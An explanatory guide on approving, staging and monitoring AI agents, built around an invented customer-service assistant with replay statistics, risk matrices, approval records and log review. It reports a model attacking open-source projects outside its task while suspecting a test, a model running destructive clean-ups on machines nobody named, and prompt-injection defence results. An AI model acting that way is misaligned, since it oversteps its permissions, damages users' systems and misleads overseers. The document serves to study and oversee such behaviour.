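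The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks, and in 60 of 499 runs the model attacked open-source projects outside the task. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

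In the invented company, the replay should keep the customers' typing errors and signatures, and the dummy sending tool should have the same name as the real one. The assistant's clock should match the email's date, because a July email that arrives in October is another clue that this is a test.

### What zero in 2,000 means

The replay in the invented company also checked for replies sent without anyone reading them first. Confirmation was on throughout, and the dummy sending tool recorded no attempts to send a reply before somebody had approved it in 2,000 emails. The true rate may still be above zero.

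If the assistant does this at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no case in *n* independent emails is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The reviewer looks for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the result is called the rule of three. For 2,000 emails, the upper bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At 900 emails a day, that is 1.35 unread replies a day. If the true rate were any higher, a replay of this size would have shown at least one case more than 95% of the time. In an example from Sheahan and Carroll that follows the same rule, 100,000 conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one case of something that happens at a rate of 0.003%.

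The company can also use the rule to decide how many emails to replay. To show that something happens less than once a day, it needs to replay three days' mail, or 2,700 emails, and find no cases. For less than once a week, it needs three weeks' mail, which is 13,500 emails if staff work five days a week. A single case among the 2,000 emails would raise the upper bound to about 0.24%, or just over two a day.

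This method can't measure the risk of very rare disasters. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At the invented company, an event at that rate would still happen about once every 220 working days. Replays also can't put an upper limit on how often attacks will succeed, because an attacker who finds an email that works can send it again.

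The bound of 1.35 a day also holds only while the work and settings match the replay. Small changes can have large effects. When the UK AI Security Institute stated more explicitly in Astra's instructions that the internet was off limits, out-of-scope attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to two in 500. Rates can also drift without a change of model. In OpenAI's data, the rate for the typical category varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

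In the invented company, staff habits matter most. One employee who presses "do not ask again" sends between seven and eight replies a day without reading them, more than five times the upper bound for the whole company. The calculation is still correct, but it covers only what the assistant does while confirmation is on.

### Running a pilot

To learn about people's habits, the company has to watch them use the assistant. In a pilot, a small group does real work with it for a limited time. OpenAI does something similar before its releases. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses.

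A pilot can also check a simulation's predictions. Simulated Codex tasks had suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its own staff used the model. But in a pilot, such actions can do real damage. One user allowed Sol to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When Sol couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them. It later reported that work might have been lost.

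The invented company chooses 12 employees, including some who dislike the idea, because volunteers may be unusually careful or enthusiastic. In four weeks they answer about 1,800 emails. The pilot measures how long they take to check a draft and whether they notice mistakes. For the second question, the reviewer plants another customer's address in 100 drafts, and the mail system blocks any of these that an employee tries to send. Suppose staff catch 70 of them. Combined with the 0.45% error rate from the replay, this gives

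900 × 0.0045 × 0.30 ≈ 1.2

replies a day that reach a customer with somebody else's data. Neither the replay nor the pilot could have produced this figure alone. It assumes that real mistakes are as easy to notice as planted ones, and that staff who know about the pilot check no more carefully than they will later.

Suppose also that nobody in the pilot presses "do not ask again". The sample size here is the pilot's 12 people, because each press is a person's decision. Using the 1,800 emails instead would make the upper bound too small. If 25 of the company's 120 employees were going to press the button, a random group of 12 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The pilot therefore can't rule out 25 such employees, who would send nearly 190 unread replies a day.

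The four-week pilot is also too short to show how habits develop. The Claude Code users who turned on full auto-approve in more than 40% of sessions had used the tool for about 750 sessions. If one email counts as a session, an employee in the invented company would need about 100 working days to reach that number. Programming sessions and emails are very different, but the comparison suggests that four weeks without problems are weak evidence of how employees will behave in the sixth month.

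If the company can't remove the button, it can make a staged rollout a condition of approval. Either way, the reviewer should record the forecast of 1.2 misdirected replies a day, along with the model version, the settings and the share of mistakes staff caught. The replay setup and marking rules should stay unchanged until someone has compared the forecast with the logs. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its simulation too much in the meantime.

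## Deciding, and writing an approval that can be checked

The invented company's assistant is forecast to send 1.2 replies a day containing another customer's data, or about 300 a year. The head of customer service has to decide whether that is acceptable and under what conditions the assistant may run.

### Severity, likelihood and reversibility

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists factors that raise impact and likelihood. Impact is greater when the work tolerates few errors, or when the agent can access sensitive data or outside systems, make changes, or take actions that are hard to reverse. Likelihood rises with the agent's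 autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, and exposure to outside systems. It also rises if a vendor runs the agent and the customer can't see how it works.

An action may be technically easy to undo and still have lasting consequences. In the invented company, an employee can delete a draft reply that promises a refund, but once the reply is sent, the customer may hold the company to the promise.

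IMDA includes a case from Dayos, an automation company that gave its internal IT requests to an agent. Dayos first scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection afterwards. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent is not allowed to handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

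Dayos saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case gives no error rates. Dayos also rates access requests as fully reversible, which is questionable because people still know what they have read after their access is withdrawn.

### How a risk matrix can mislead

Many organisations combine severity and likelihood in a risk matrix, a grid with frequency categories on one axis, severity categories on the other and a rating in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, made four objections. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Its categories are a poor guide to spending on safeguards. Choosing a category also takes judgement, so two people may give the same risk opposite ratings.

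*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the top frequency rating, but the first leak's severity is rated negligible. The matrix therefore rates the first leak as medium risk and the second as high, although the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

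The same thing can happen in the invented company. Suppose its matrix defines "frequent" as more than once a week, "minor" as under £500 and "major" as over £2,500. It rates frequent minor harm as medium and occasional major harm as high.

| Risk (invented figures) | Times a year | Cost each time | Matrix rating | Cost a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A reply contains another customer's data | 300 | £200 | medium | £60,000 |
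| The assistant wrongly merges two customers' records | 10 | £3,000 | high | £30,000 |

The company would deal with the merges first, although they cost half as much. The £200 figure is also doubtful, because it covers only an apology and some staff time. That is about right for most customers, but if the reply gives a woman's new address to a former partner she has fled from, the harm is far greater, and no single severity category fits both cases.

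Matrices do worst when severe harms are rare and frequent ones are mild, which is common where people already manage the risks. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's argument with a matrix that has only "low" and "high" on each axis. It rates low–low as low risk, high–high as high risk and the other two cells as medium. Let frequency *f* and severity *s* run from 0 to 1, with the categories divided at 0.5, and suppose that all hazards lie on the line

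*f* = 0.75 − *s*.

A hazard with *s* = 0.35 and *f* = 0.40 has a risk (*f* × *s*) of 0.14, and the matrix rates it low. A hazard with *s* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.05 has a risk of only 0.035, but the matrix rates it medium. Both lie on the line *f* = 0.75 − *s*, where every hazard rated medium carries less risk than every hazard rated low, so ranking these hazards at random would be better than using the matrix.

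Vatanpour and colleagues then tried a matrix on Canadian data for 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, though the risks rated "low" differed by a factor of 1,000. It reversed rankings only when the researchers added four made-up hazards to fill a gap in the data. They concluded that matrices can inform decisions but shouldn't drive them. The evidence is weak even for that limited role, because the study covered only 12 infections and few were rated above low.

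Some risk matrices are faulty by design. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, most of the papers examined in one review had matrices with inconsistently coloured cells, so that some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

Krisper would replace the matrix with estimated ranges for frequency and loss. A program draws many values from these ranges and calculates how likely the total loss is to exceed any given amount. Managers then compare the result with what they are willing to tolerate. The invented company can do a rough version by hand. The replay suggested between two and eight drafts a day with another customer's data, and the pilot suggests that staff miss between 22% and 40% of them. Multiplying the two low figures and the two high ones gives a range from 0.4 to about 3 misdirected replies a day. The head of customer service might be accepting anywhere from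 100 to 750 a year, which she couldn't have known from a rating of "medium". Krisper admits that ranges don't help with a risk nobody has thought of.

Reviewers can also keep the grid and repair it. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) bases warning levels on probability forecasts of how severe a hazard or its impact will be, so people can score the warnings afterwards. An approval can likewise replace "unlikely", which nobody can show was wrong, with a forecast that reviewers can check, such as fewer than four misdirected replies in eight weeks.

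### Refuse, approve, limit or stage

An organisation may be able to do without the agent. The agencies advise organisations to consider eliminating low-value work as an alternative to automating it, and IMDA notes that a fixed workflow suits some tasks better than an agent. In the invented company, a tracking link in the order confirmation could prevent many of the emails asking where a parcel is.

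For the remaining emails, the head of customer service decides on each action separately. She refuses to let the assistant change customer records, because the task doesn't need it and mistakes are hard to undo. She approves drafting from the folder of standard letters, since an employee can throw away a bad draft. She limits order lookups to the customer whose address the email came from.

Sending replies is harder to decide, and she won't accept 300 misdirected ones a year. She has the developer add a check that blocks any reply containing another customer's address or order number. The reviewer replays a fresh sample of 2,000 emails, because the developer has already seen the nine mistakes in the first one. This time, one bad draft gets past the check. If staff still miss 30% of such drafts, the new forecast is

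900 × 0.0005 × 0.30 ≈ 0.14

misdirected replies a day, or one every seven or eight working days. A single case is weak evidence, and the true figure could be as high as 0.65 a day.

She therefore approves sending in stages. In the first stage, 30 employees use the assistant for eight weeks and answer about 9,000 emails. The forecast is that one or two of these replies will contain the wrong customer's data. She decides in advance to stop the expansion if four or more do. If the forecast is right, the chance of reaching four is only about 5%. If the true rate is at the top of the range, the chance is about 90%. Someone has to check every sent reply to count these errors. Checking only for another customer's data takes about a minute per reply, or 150 hours in total.

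OpenAI recommends an "expansion gate" of this kind before an agent's reach increases, and asks teams to confirm that monitoring and recovery will still work afterwards. The agencies also want organisations to be able to reduce an agent's access and autonomy after failures.

### What a checkable record contains

An approval is checkable if two people who compare it with the settings and the logs would agree on whether a given use falls within it. Here is the invented company's original entry, with one that meets this test:

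| Item | Vague entry | Checkable entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Drafting replies | Replies to customers' emails about orders, deliveries and returns; not complaints or account closures |
| Users | Customer service | The 30 employees in the access group "Assistant, stage 1" |
| Tools and versions | Email, documents, customer data | 13 of the 23 tools, as in the attached list fetched from the servers on 9 October 2026; model and connector versions as listed |
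| Accounts | Staff accounts | Each employee's own account for mail and documents; a new read-only account for the database, with a log linking every lookup to an employee |
| Data | Customer data | The shared mailbox, the standard letters, and the orders of the customer who wrote; no payment history |
| Permitted actions | Helping staff | Save a draft; reply within an existing conversation. Never start a new email, share a file, change a record or promise money |
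| Who confirms what | Staff check the output | The employee opens and reads each reply before confirming it; nobody uses "do not ask again" |
| Expected use | Regular | About 225 replies a day, with no more than two order lookups per reply |
| Owner | The department | The head of customer service, by name, and a named deputy |
| Expiry | Until further notice | 31 March 2027; result of the first stage due on 4 December 2026 |
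| Re-review triggers | Major changes | A new or altered tool, a new model, wider account rights, use of "do not ask again", a fourth misdirected reply, more than 300 replies in a day, or a new owner |

The expected amounts are easy to leave out, but a reviewer needs them to tell whether a number in the log is surprising. If the 30 employees sent 600 replies one day, they might be using the assistant for other work or confirming drafts unread. The cause could also be innocent, such as a delivery strike, so the reviewer should ask about a high number before assuming misuse.

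The record should also distinguish limits that the system enforces from those that depend on people or on instructions to the model. In this product, the administrator can switch off file sharing but can't remove the "do not ask again" button, and no setting stops the assistant from promising money. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA prefers system-level controls for human approval where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" instructions in its prompt.

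*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also raises the question of whether approvals that people passively click through create an illusion of oversight. The invented entry therefore uses the words "opens and reads", although the log may record only a click.

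Someone also needs to be able to end the use quickly. OpenAI notes that stopping an agent and withdrawing its access are separate operations, because credentials the agent has already passed to another service may still work. The record should specify who can do each and what must happen before the agent may restart.

The approval expires on 12 October, nearly six months after the start. Unlike the four-week pilot, that is long enough to show how staff habits develop. The access group should lapse on the same day so that the assistant does not stay in use without approval.

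### What official guidance and the law require

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the six-agency guidance on 1 May. The agencies ask organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and increase access and autonomy in phases. They also ask organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents and periodically compare it with the agents that are actually running. Any agent missing from the registry should get no access. The comparison would reveal a second assistant that an employee had set up privately on the company's systems, but not that staff were using the approved one for something else.

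The agencies advise against giving agents sensitive tasks at all, so the invented company also has to record that it is departing from their advice and who accepted the departure.

Singapore's framework covers similar topics. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's January announcement, describes its four parts: limiting risks at the start, keeping people accountable, technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, adding advice on managing changes and on monitoring how often and how quickly people override an agent. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

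In the United States, NIST has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has summarised responses to a public request for information on agent security. OpenAI cites both among efforts to extend existing security frameworks to agents. The agencies also refer readers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and covers AI in general.

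The EU AI Act is binding, but its most relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, such as turning off confirmation to clear a backlog. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks assessing creditworthiness, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

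These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. An amending law moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

The invented assistant would probably not be high-risk if it only answered questions about parcels, but it could be if it were used to rank job applications. The Act has a separate rule that people should know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. That rule was due to apply from August 2026, and it could matter if replies went out without anyone at the company reading them first. If the company comes under EU data protection law, that law already covers the customer records and may require its own impact assessment.

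Under the Act and the guidance from the agencies and IMDA, people remain responsible for an AI system and have to keep monitoring it once it is in use. The agencies and IMDA also recommend limiting access and requiring human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. All three are much less specific about frequencies and thresholds. The agencies don't say how often to check the registry or what results justify wider access, and IMDA doesn't weight its risk factors or say what level of risk should lead to refusal. The Act specifies how long to keep logs but sets no limit on errors. The invented company therefore had to choose its own limit of four misdirected replies, and should record its reasons.

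### When approval becomes too heavy

Approval on this scale takes a lot of staff time. In the invented company, the two replays, the tabletop exercise and the count of misdirected replies take about 370 hours. The delay may use up even more. If the assistant saves two minutes per email, or 30 hours a day across the company, each working week of waiting loses 150 hours. After two and a half weeks, the company has lost more time to waiting than to the review.

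Staff may also stop asking for approval. OpenAI warns that controls which get in the way of legitimate work can push people towards less governed alternatives. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that permissions which end after each task are safer but inconvenient for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

The usual answer is to make the review proportionate to the risk. This is right, but somebody has to decide which requests get the short review, and using a matrix for that would bring back Cox's objections. A few yes-or-no questions are harder to get wrong:

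- Can the agent do anything that nobody can undo?
- Can it read text written by outsiders?
- Can it reach personal data, or anything its user couldn't open directly?

If all three answers are no, a team leader could approve the request the same day, with a short record and an expiry date. An assistant that only searches the company's returns policy would qualify, but the email assistant would not, because all three of its answers are yes. The answers should come from the tool list and the accounts, because people who want a quick approval have a reason to describe their project as harmless.

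Changes to an approved agent also need a proportionate review. If staff ask for a tool that checks parcels, the assistant will read text from the delivery firm, so the reviewer can't approve it the same day. But the reviewer can test that one connection on a few hundred old emails and answer within a week, without repeating the whole review. A slow answer would make staff more likely to add a parcel tool themselves.

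## Reviewing actual use against the approval

In the invented company, the first stage ended in December with one misdirected reply, in line with the forecast. The head of customer service then extended the approval to all 120 employees from 11 January. The conditions stayed the same, and the expected amount rose to 900 replies a day. Thirty working days later, a reviewer checks whether people are using the assistant as the record says. The work has six steps:

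1. Collect the logs of the agent's tool calls.
2. Join the calls into sessions, so that everything the agent did for one request is in one place.
3. Group the sessions by purpose.
4. Compare the groups with the approval record.
5. Look into the differences by reading examples and talking to the people involved.
6. Remove access, change the record or stop the use.

Outsiders such as Stein, who had only download counts, can do very little of this review, but organisations struggle with it too. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects problems from 87 papers and three NIST workshops. Workshop participants were often unsure what to measure and what to do after noticing an anomaly. They also wanted "deviation thresholds", which would trigger a review or a correction. The invented company wrote its thresholds into the approval as expected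 amounts and re-review triggers.

### What the logs have to contain

OpenAI's minimum log, described earlier, is enough for investigating a single action. Comparing thousands of actions with a record takes a few more fields:

| Field | Why the reviewer needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Employee (or a pseudonym) and account | To see whether a difference comes from everyone or from a few people |
| Session and request identifiers | To join the calls that belong together |
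| Time and order of the calls | To see what the agent had read before it acted |
| Model, agent and connector versions | To tell a change in the product from a change in its use |
| Tool and connector | To compare with the approved list |
| Target, such as the record opened or the address written to | To notice a permitted tool used on the wrong thing |
| How the call was allowed | To separate a person's confirmation from a standing permission |
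| Result, including errors and refusals | To tell attempts from completed actions |

Logs often lack detail on how a call was allowed. If a log records only "accepted", a reviewer can't tell whether the employee had just read a draft or had pressed "do not ask again" a month ago. Anthropic offers a more useful field for its agents, which separates decisions made by configuration from those made by the user, and temporary user decisions from permanent ones. Settings are a poor substitute for this field, as Michael and Roesner's test of "Needs approval" showed.

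An empty field may mean that the employee's app was too old to send that detail. According to Anthropic, its desktop app sends some details, such as the permission mode, only from certain versions onwards, so an employee with an older version could appear to have had no permission check.

Products also differ in how much content they log. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, explains that Claude Code leaves out prompts and tool inputs by default, while Claude Cowork includes full details. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, plugins from other companies appear under a placeholder name unless the log is set to capture tool details. If staff had added a parcel-tracking plugin, the reviewer would see that they were using a plugin but not which one.

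### Joining calls and finding the purpose

Opening one customer's record and then writing to a different customer may be a serious mistake, but each call looks ordinary on its own.

Some products make it easy to join log records. In Claude Cowork, all events that follow from one request share an identifier, so a reviewer can reconstruct everything the agent did in response. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is part of an open standard meant to let different products use the same field names in such logs, but the standard doesn't guarantee that the fields are filled in. For example, Axiom's *Manual instrumentation*, a guide from a company that stores logs, lists the conversation identifier as required only "when available".

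Without a shared identifier, the reviewer has to match calls to sessions by account and time. The invented company sends 900 emails in an eight-hour day, or nearly two a minute, so matching by time alone would often leave several candidates. Matching by the employee's account as well leaves only one plausible match for most calls. The reviewer should report the share of calls that couldn't be matched to any session. In this example, that share is 1.5% of 162,000 calls, or 2,430. The reviewer checks those for any that sent or changed data before setting the rest aside.

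Purpose is harder to review because no log field records it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes one approach, in which a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and put each into one of nine groups, such as fixing code or analysing data. Automatic records of what happened showed that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. This is a good check on whether the model classified the activity correctly, but a poor check on whether it identified the person's purpose.

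The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in those seven months, while the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. An approval based on the October figures would have described actual use poorly by April, even if nobody had changed a setting.

For the invented assistant, the groups should follow the record's wording: orders, deliveries, returns, complaints, account closures and everything else. A model can sort the sessions, and a person should check a few dozen from each group. "Everything else" needs the closest reading, because uses nobody foresaw end up there.

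### Sampling rare but serious actions

A reviewer can't read 27,000 replies, and a random sample is nearly useless for finding a handful of bad ones. Suppose four replies contain another customer's data. The chance that a random 1,000 include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1,000/27,000)<sup>4</sup> ≈ 14%.

For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read more than 14,000.

It is better to read every case in the groups where serious mistakes are most likely, and a random sample of the rest. In the invented company, the reviewer chooses:

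- all 310 replies that apparently went out unread
- all 140 others for which the assistant opened more than one customer's record
- all 420 others that drew an unhappy answer from the customer
- 500 of the remaining 26,130, picked at random.

Reviewing these 1,370 replies at a minute each takes about 23 hours. Actions that should never happen, such as a call to a tool outside the approved list, don't need sampling because a program can report each one on the same day.

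Mixing the groups together would give a badly wrong error rate. Suppose the reviewer finds a wrong delivery date in 84 of the 420 unhappy cases and in 10 of the 500 random ones. Dividing 94 by 920 gives about 10%, but the unhappy customers are heavily over-represented. Each group has to count according to its real size:

estimated total = Σ *N*<sub>h</sub> × *x*<sub>h</sub> / *n*<sub>h</sub>,

where *N*<sub>h</sub> is the number of replies in group *h*, *n*<sub>h</sub> the number read and *x*<sub>h</sub> the number with the mistake. For these two groups that is 84 + 523 = 607 replies out of 26,550, or 2.3%.

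The random 500 also test the reviewer's guess about where to look for serious mistakes. If any turn up in this random sample, the reviewer chose the other three groups badly.

### Anthropic's study of a million tool calls

The largest published review of this kind is Anthropic's autonomy study of February 2026. It draws on the use of Claude Code and on other firms' use of Claude through Anthropic's public API.

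From the API, the researchers drew 998,481 tool calls at random. Claude scored each from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 meant that nothing would follow if the action went wrong and 10 that it could do substantial harm. It also scored autonomy from 1 to 10, with low scores for agents following explicit instructions and high scores for those working independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores:

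| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |

Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as measurements. That seems wise, given that cryptocurrency trading scored only 2.2 for risk. One of the riskiest groups, building hidden ways to steal access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. The researchers suspect that much of this kind of activity was security testing, but they couldn't tell tests from real use.

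About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. The 0.8% of actions that looked irreversible still amount to about 8,000 in this sample.

The 73% is probably too high. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude's judgments that no person was involved were nearly always right, but it sometimes reported one where there was none. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound. The figure could also be too low, because a customer may check the work later in a system that Anthropic can't see. People were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

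In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions. The two trends mentioned earlier come from these data: as users gain experience, full auto-approve rises from roughly 20% to over 40% of sessions, and interruptions from 5% to around 9% of turns. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, with a median length of about 45 seconds.)

Anthropic thinks beginners approve each action in advance and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Some of the company's internal data fits this interpretation. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, so staff may have come to trust the agent more because it got better.

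A less comfortable reading is that people tire of the prompts and turn them off, and that interruptions rise for other reasons. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Many of their interruptions are also not safety checks, since about 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, finds that oversight varies with trust and time pressure, among other things, and concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

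The averages don't show which of the two readings is right, because they don't show how often users interrupted in sessions with auto-approve. For example, if all sessions had the same number of turns, and users never interrupted in the 40% with auto-approve but interrupted in 15% of turns in the other 60%, the average would still be 9%. An organisation can find out which reading fits its own staff by counting interruptions separately in sessions with auto-approve.

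The study has other limits. It covers one provider over a few months. Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data. They analyzed each API call separately and couldn't group calls into sessions, so two calls that looked harmless but were dangerous together would have been scored as harmless. Agents that make many calls count for more than those that make few, and software engineering made up nearly half the sample.

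The percentages are therefore a poor benchmark for other organisations. The invented assistant makes about six tool calls per email, one of which sends a reply that nobody can take back. So about 17% of its actions are irreversible, roughly 20 times Anthropic's average, even though it is working exactly as approved.

### What people's reactions reveal

Reviewers who compare actual use with the approval record can find only the differences that someone thought to measure, so they may miss failures that are visible only in how people respond to them.

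*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for such failures in ChatGPT. A reasoning model reads past conversations from users whose settings allow it and picks out those in which the user's mood gets worse. It then considers whether ChatGPT did something that could have caused this, and quotes its evidence. A model then groups the cases by theme so that researchers can see patterns they hadn't asked about.

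One user wanted a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT didn't ask for clarification or make a backup, and it wrote code that deleted entire rows. The conversation looked fine until the user came back and reported that all the data was gone. Another user waited hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background but couldn't.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. Reviewing them is therefore a good way to find violations, but most violations may still be elsewhere. If a tenth of conversations worsened, for example, they would contain only about 18% of all violations. People also get annoyed for reasons unrelated to the agent, and they may be happy with a wrong answer.

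GPT-5 did this work better than the older o1 and o3. On a set of cases labelled by experts, it found more of the real problems, with fewer false alarms per real problem found. Sheahan's results come from OpenAI's own products, but the method needs only conversations and a capable model.

Asking people for feedback is a weaker alternative. In workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

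In the invented company, customers react by writing back, and staff react by rewriting or deleting drafts. A model flags the 420 unhappy answers mentioned above, and the reviewer reads them. Three came from customers who had received somebody else's data, close to the forecast of about four for 30 days. Three is a minimum, because some people will delete a stranger's address without writing back. Another 11 customers had waited at home for a courier to collect a return, because the assistant had made up a collection service that the company doesn't offer. Neither the threat model nor the walkthrough listed this failure, so no count in the review would have included it.

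### Turning past use into limits

The same logs can help control the agent in future. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that derives limits on an agent's tool calls from what the agent did in similar earlier tasks. Most of the team work at the AI search company Perplexity.

RATION first sorts past requests into a few task categories. For each category, it lists the allowed tools and records how many tool calls the agent normally needs, how many of those calls change data or contact an outside party, and how much text the model processes. The limit for each quantity is the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of past tasks stayed at or below. When a new request arrives, a language model picks the category and adds any limits the user stated, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum payment.

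A conventional program then checks each call. It blocks any call that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would take the task over one of the usual quantities, the program holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider. The agent may propose the call again if the task needs it. After each of these checks, the program raises that quantity by half so that it doesn't constantly interrupt long tasks.

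These running totals catch harm that builds up over many calls, which checks on single calls miss. In one of the researchers' examples, text planted in a log file gets an agent to restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service unavailable.

Du and colleagues tested RATION against prompt injection on four sets of simulated tasks:

| Test set | Successful attacks, without → with RATION | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
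| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

Some of the 13 other defences stopped more attacks on DTap or AgentDyn, but they left the agent much less able to complete its tasks. One that strictly limits the available tools cut the success rate of attacks on DTap to 11.2%, and the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack.

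Most of the protection came from the limits the user stated rather than from history. On AgentDyn, these limits alone cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of allowed tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the usual quantities lowered it to 1.4%. In DTap's telecoms tasks, the list cut the rate from 14.7% to 6.4%, but the usual quantities stopped no further attacks. A company could therefore get much of the benefit by writing specific limits into its approval.

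The success rate on the telecoms tasks rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7% when attackers knew about RATION and could keep trying. All the successes from these repeated attempts relied on altering tool descriptions, which RATION treats as accurate, and restoring the original descriptions cut the rate to 1.2%. RATION also checks only calls, not text. In one attack the agent correctly looked up a bill of $75.89 but told the user it was $80. RATION would likewise miss an invented courier collection, or a misdirected reply that took no more calls than a correct one.

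The method depends heavily on what is in the history. Du and colleagues used runs without attacks. If the invented company fed in its own logs unfiltered, sessions in which staff let replies go out unread would help define normal behaviour. The reviewer should therefore compare the logs with the record and remove out-of-scope sessions before anyone sets automatic limits.

The company would also have to choose how often to interrupt people. If it set the threshold for tool calls at the 95th percentile, about 45 of its 900 daily emails would exceed it even with no attack. At the 99th percentile, which Du and colleagues mention as an option, nine would. An employee who had to decide on each email would review nine more carefully than 45.

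### Respecting staff privacy

A log detailed enough for this review also records how each employee works, and it may contain customers' letters. Rao and colleagues quote a description of this problem as a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". Anthropic protects its customers by showing only groups of actions with enough calls and customers, so a task that very few customers perform doesn't appear in its study. This would be a serious gap for an employer, because the use that matters most may come from two or three people.

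The invented company deals with this by reviewing staff activity in stages. Before the launch, it told staff what the log records, who can read it, how long the company keeps it and that nobody will use it in appraisals. The reviewer sees pseudonyms and starts with tool names, times and approvals, then opens session text only for the groups chosen above. To identify someone, the reviewer needs a written reason and a privacy officer's agreement. Depending on the country, the law may also require the company to consult staff representatives.

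Pseudonyms give limited protection in an office of 120 people, because anyone who knows the shift rota can often work out who sent a reply at 7.40 on a Tuesday. This is a reason to choose a reviewer from outside the customer-service department and to delete the text after the review.

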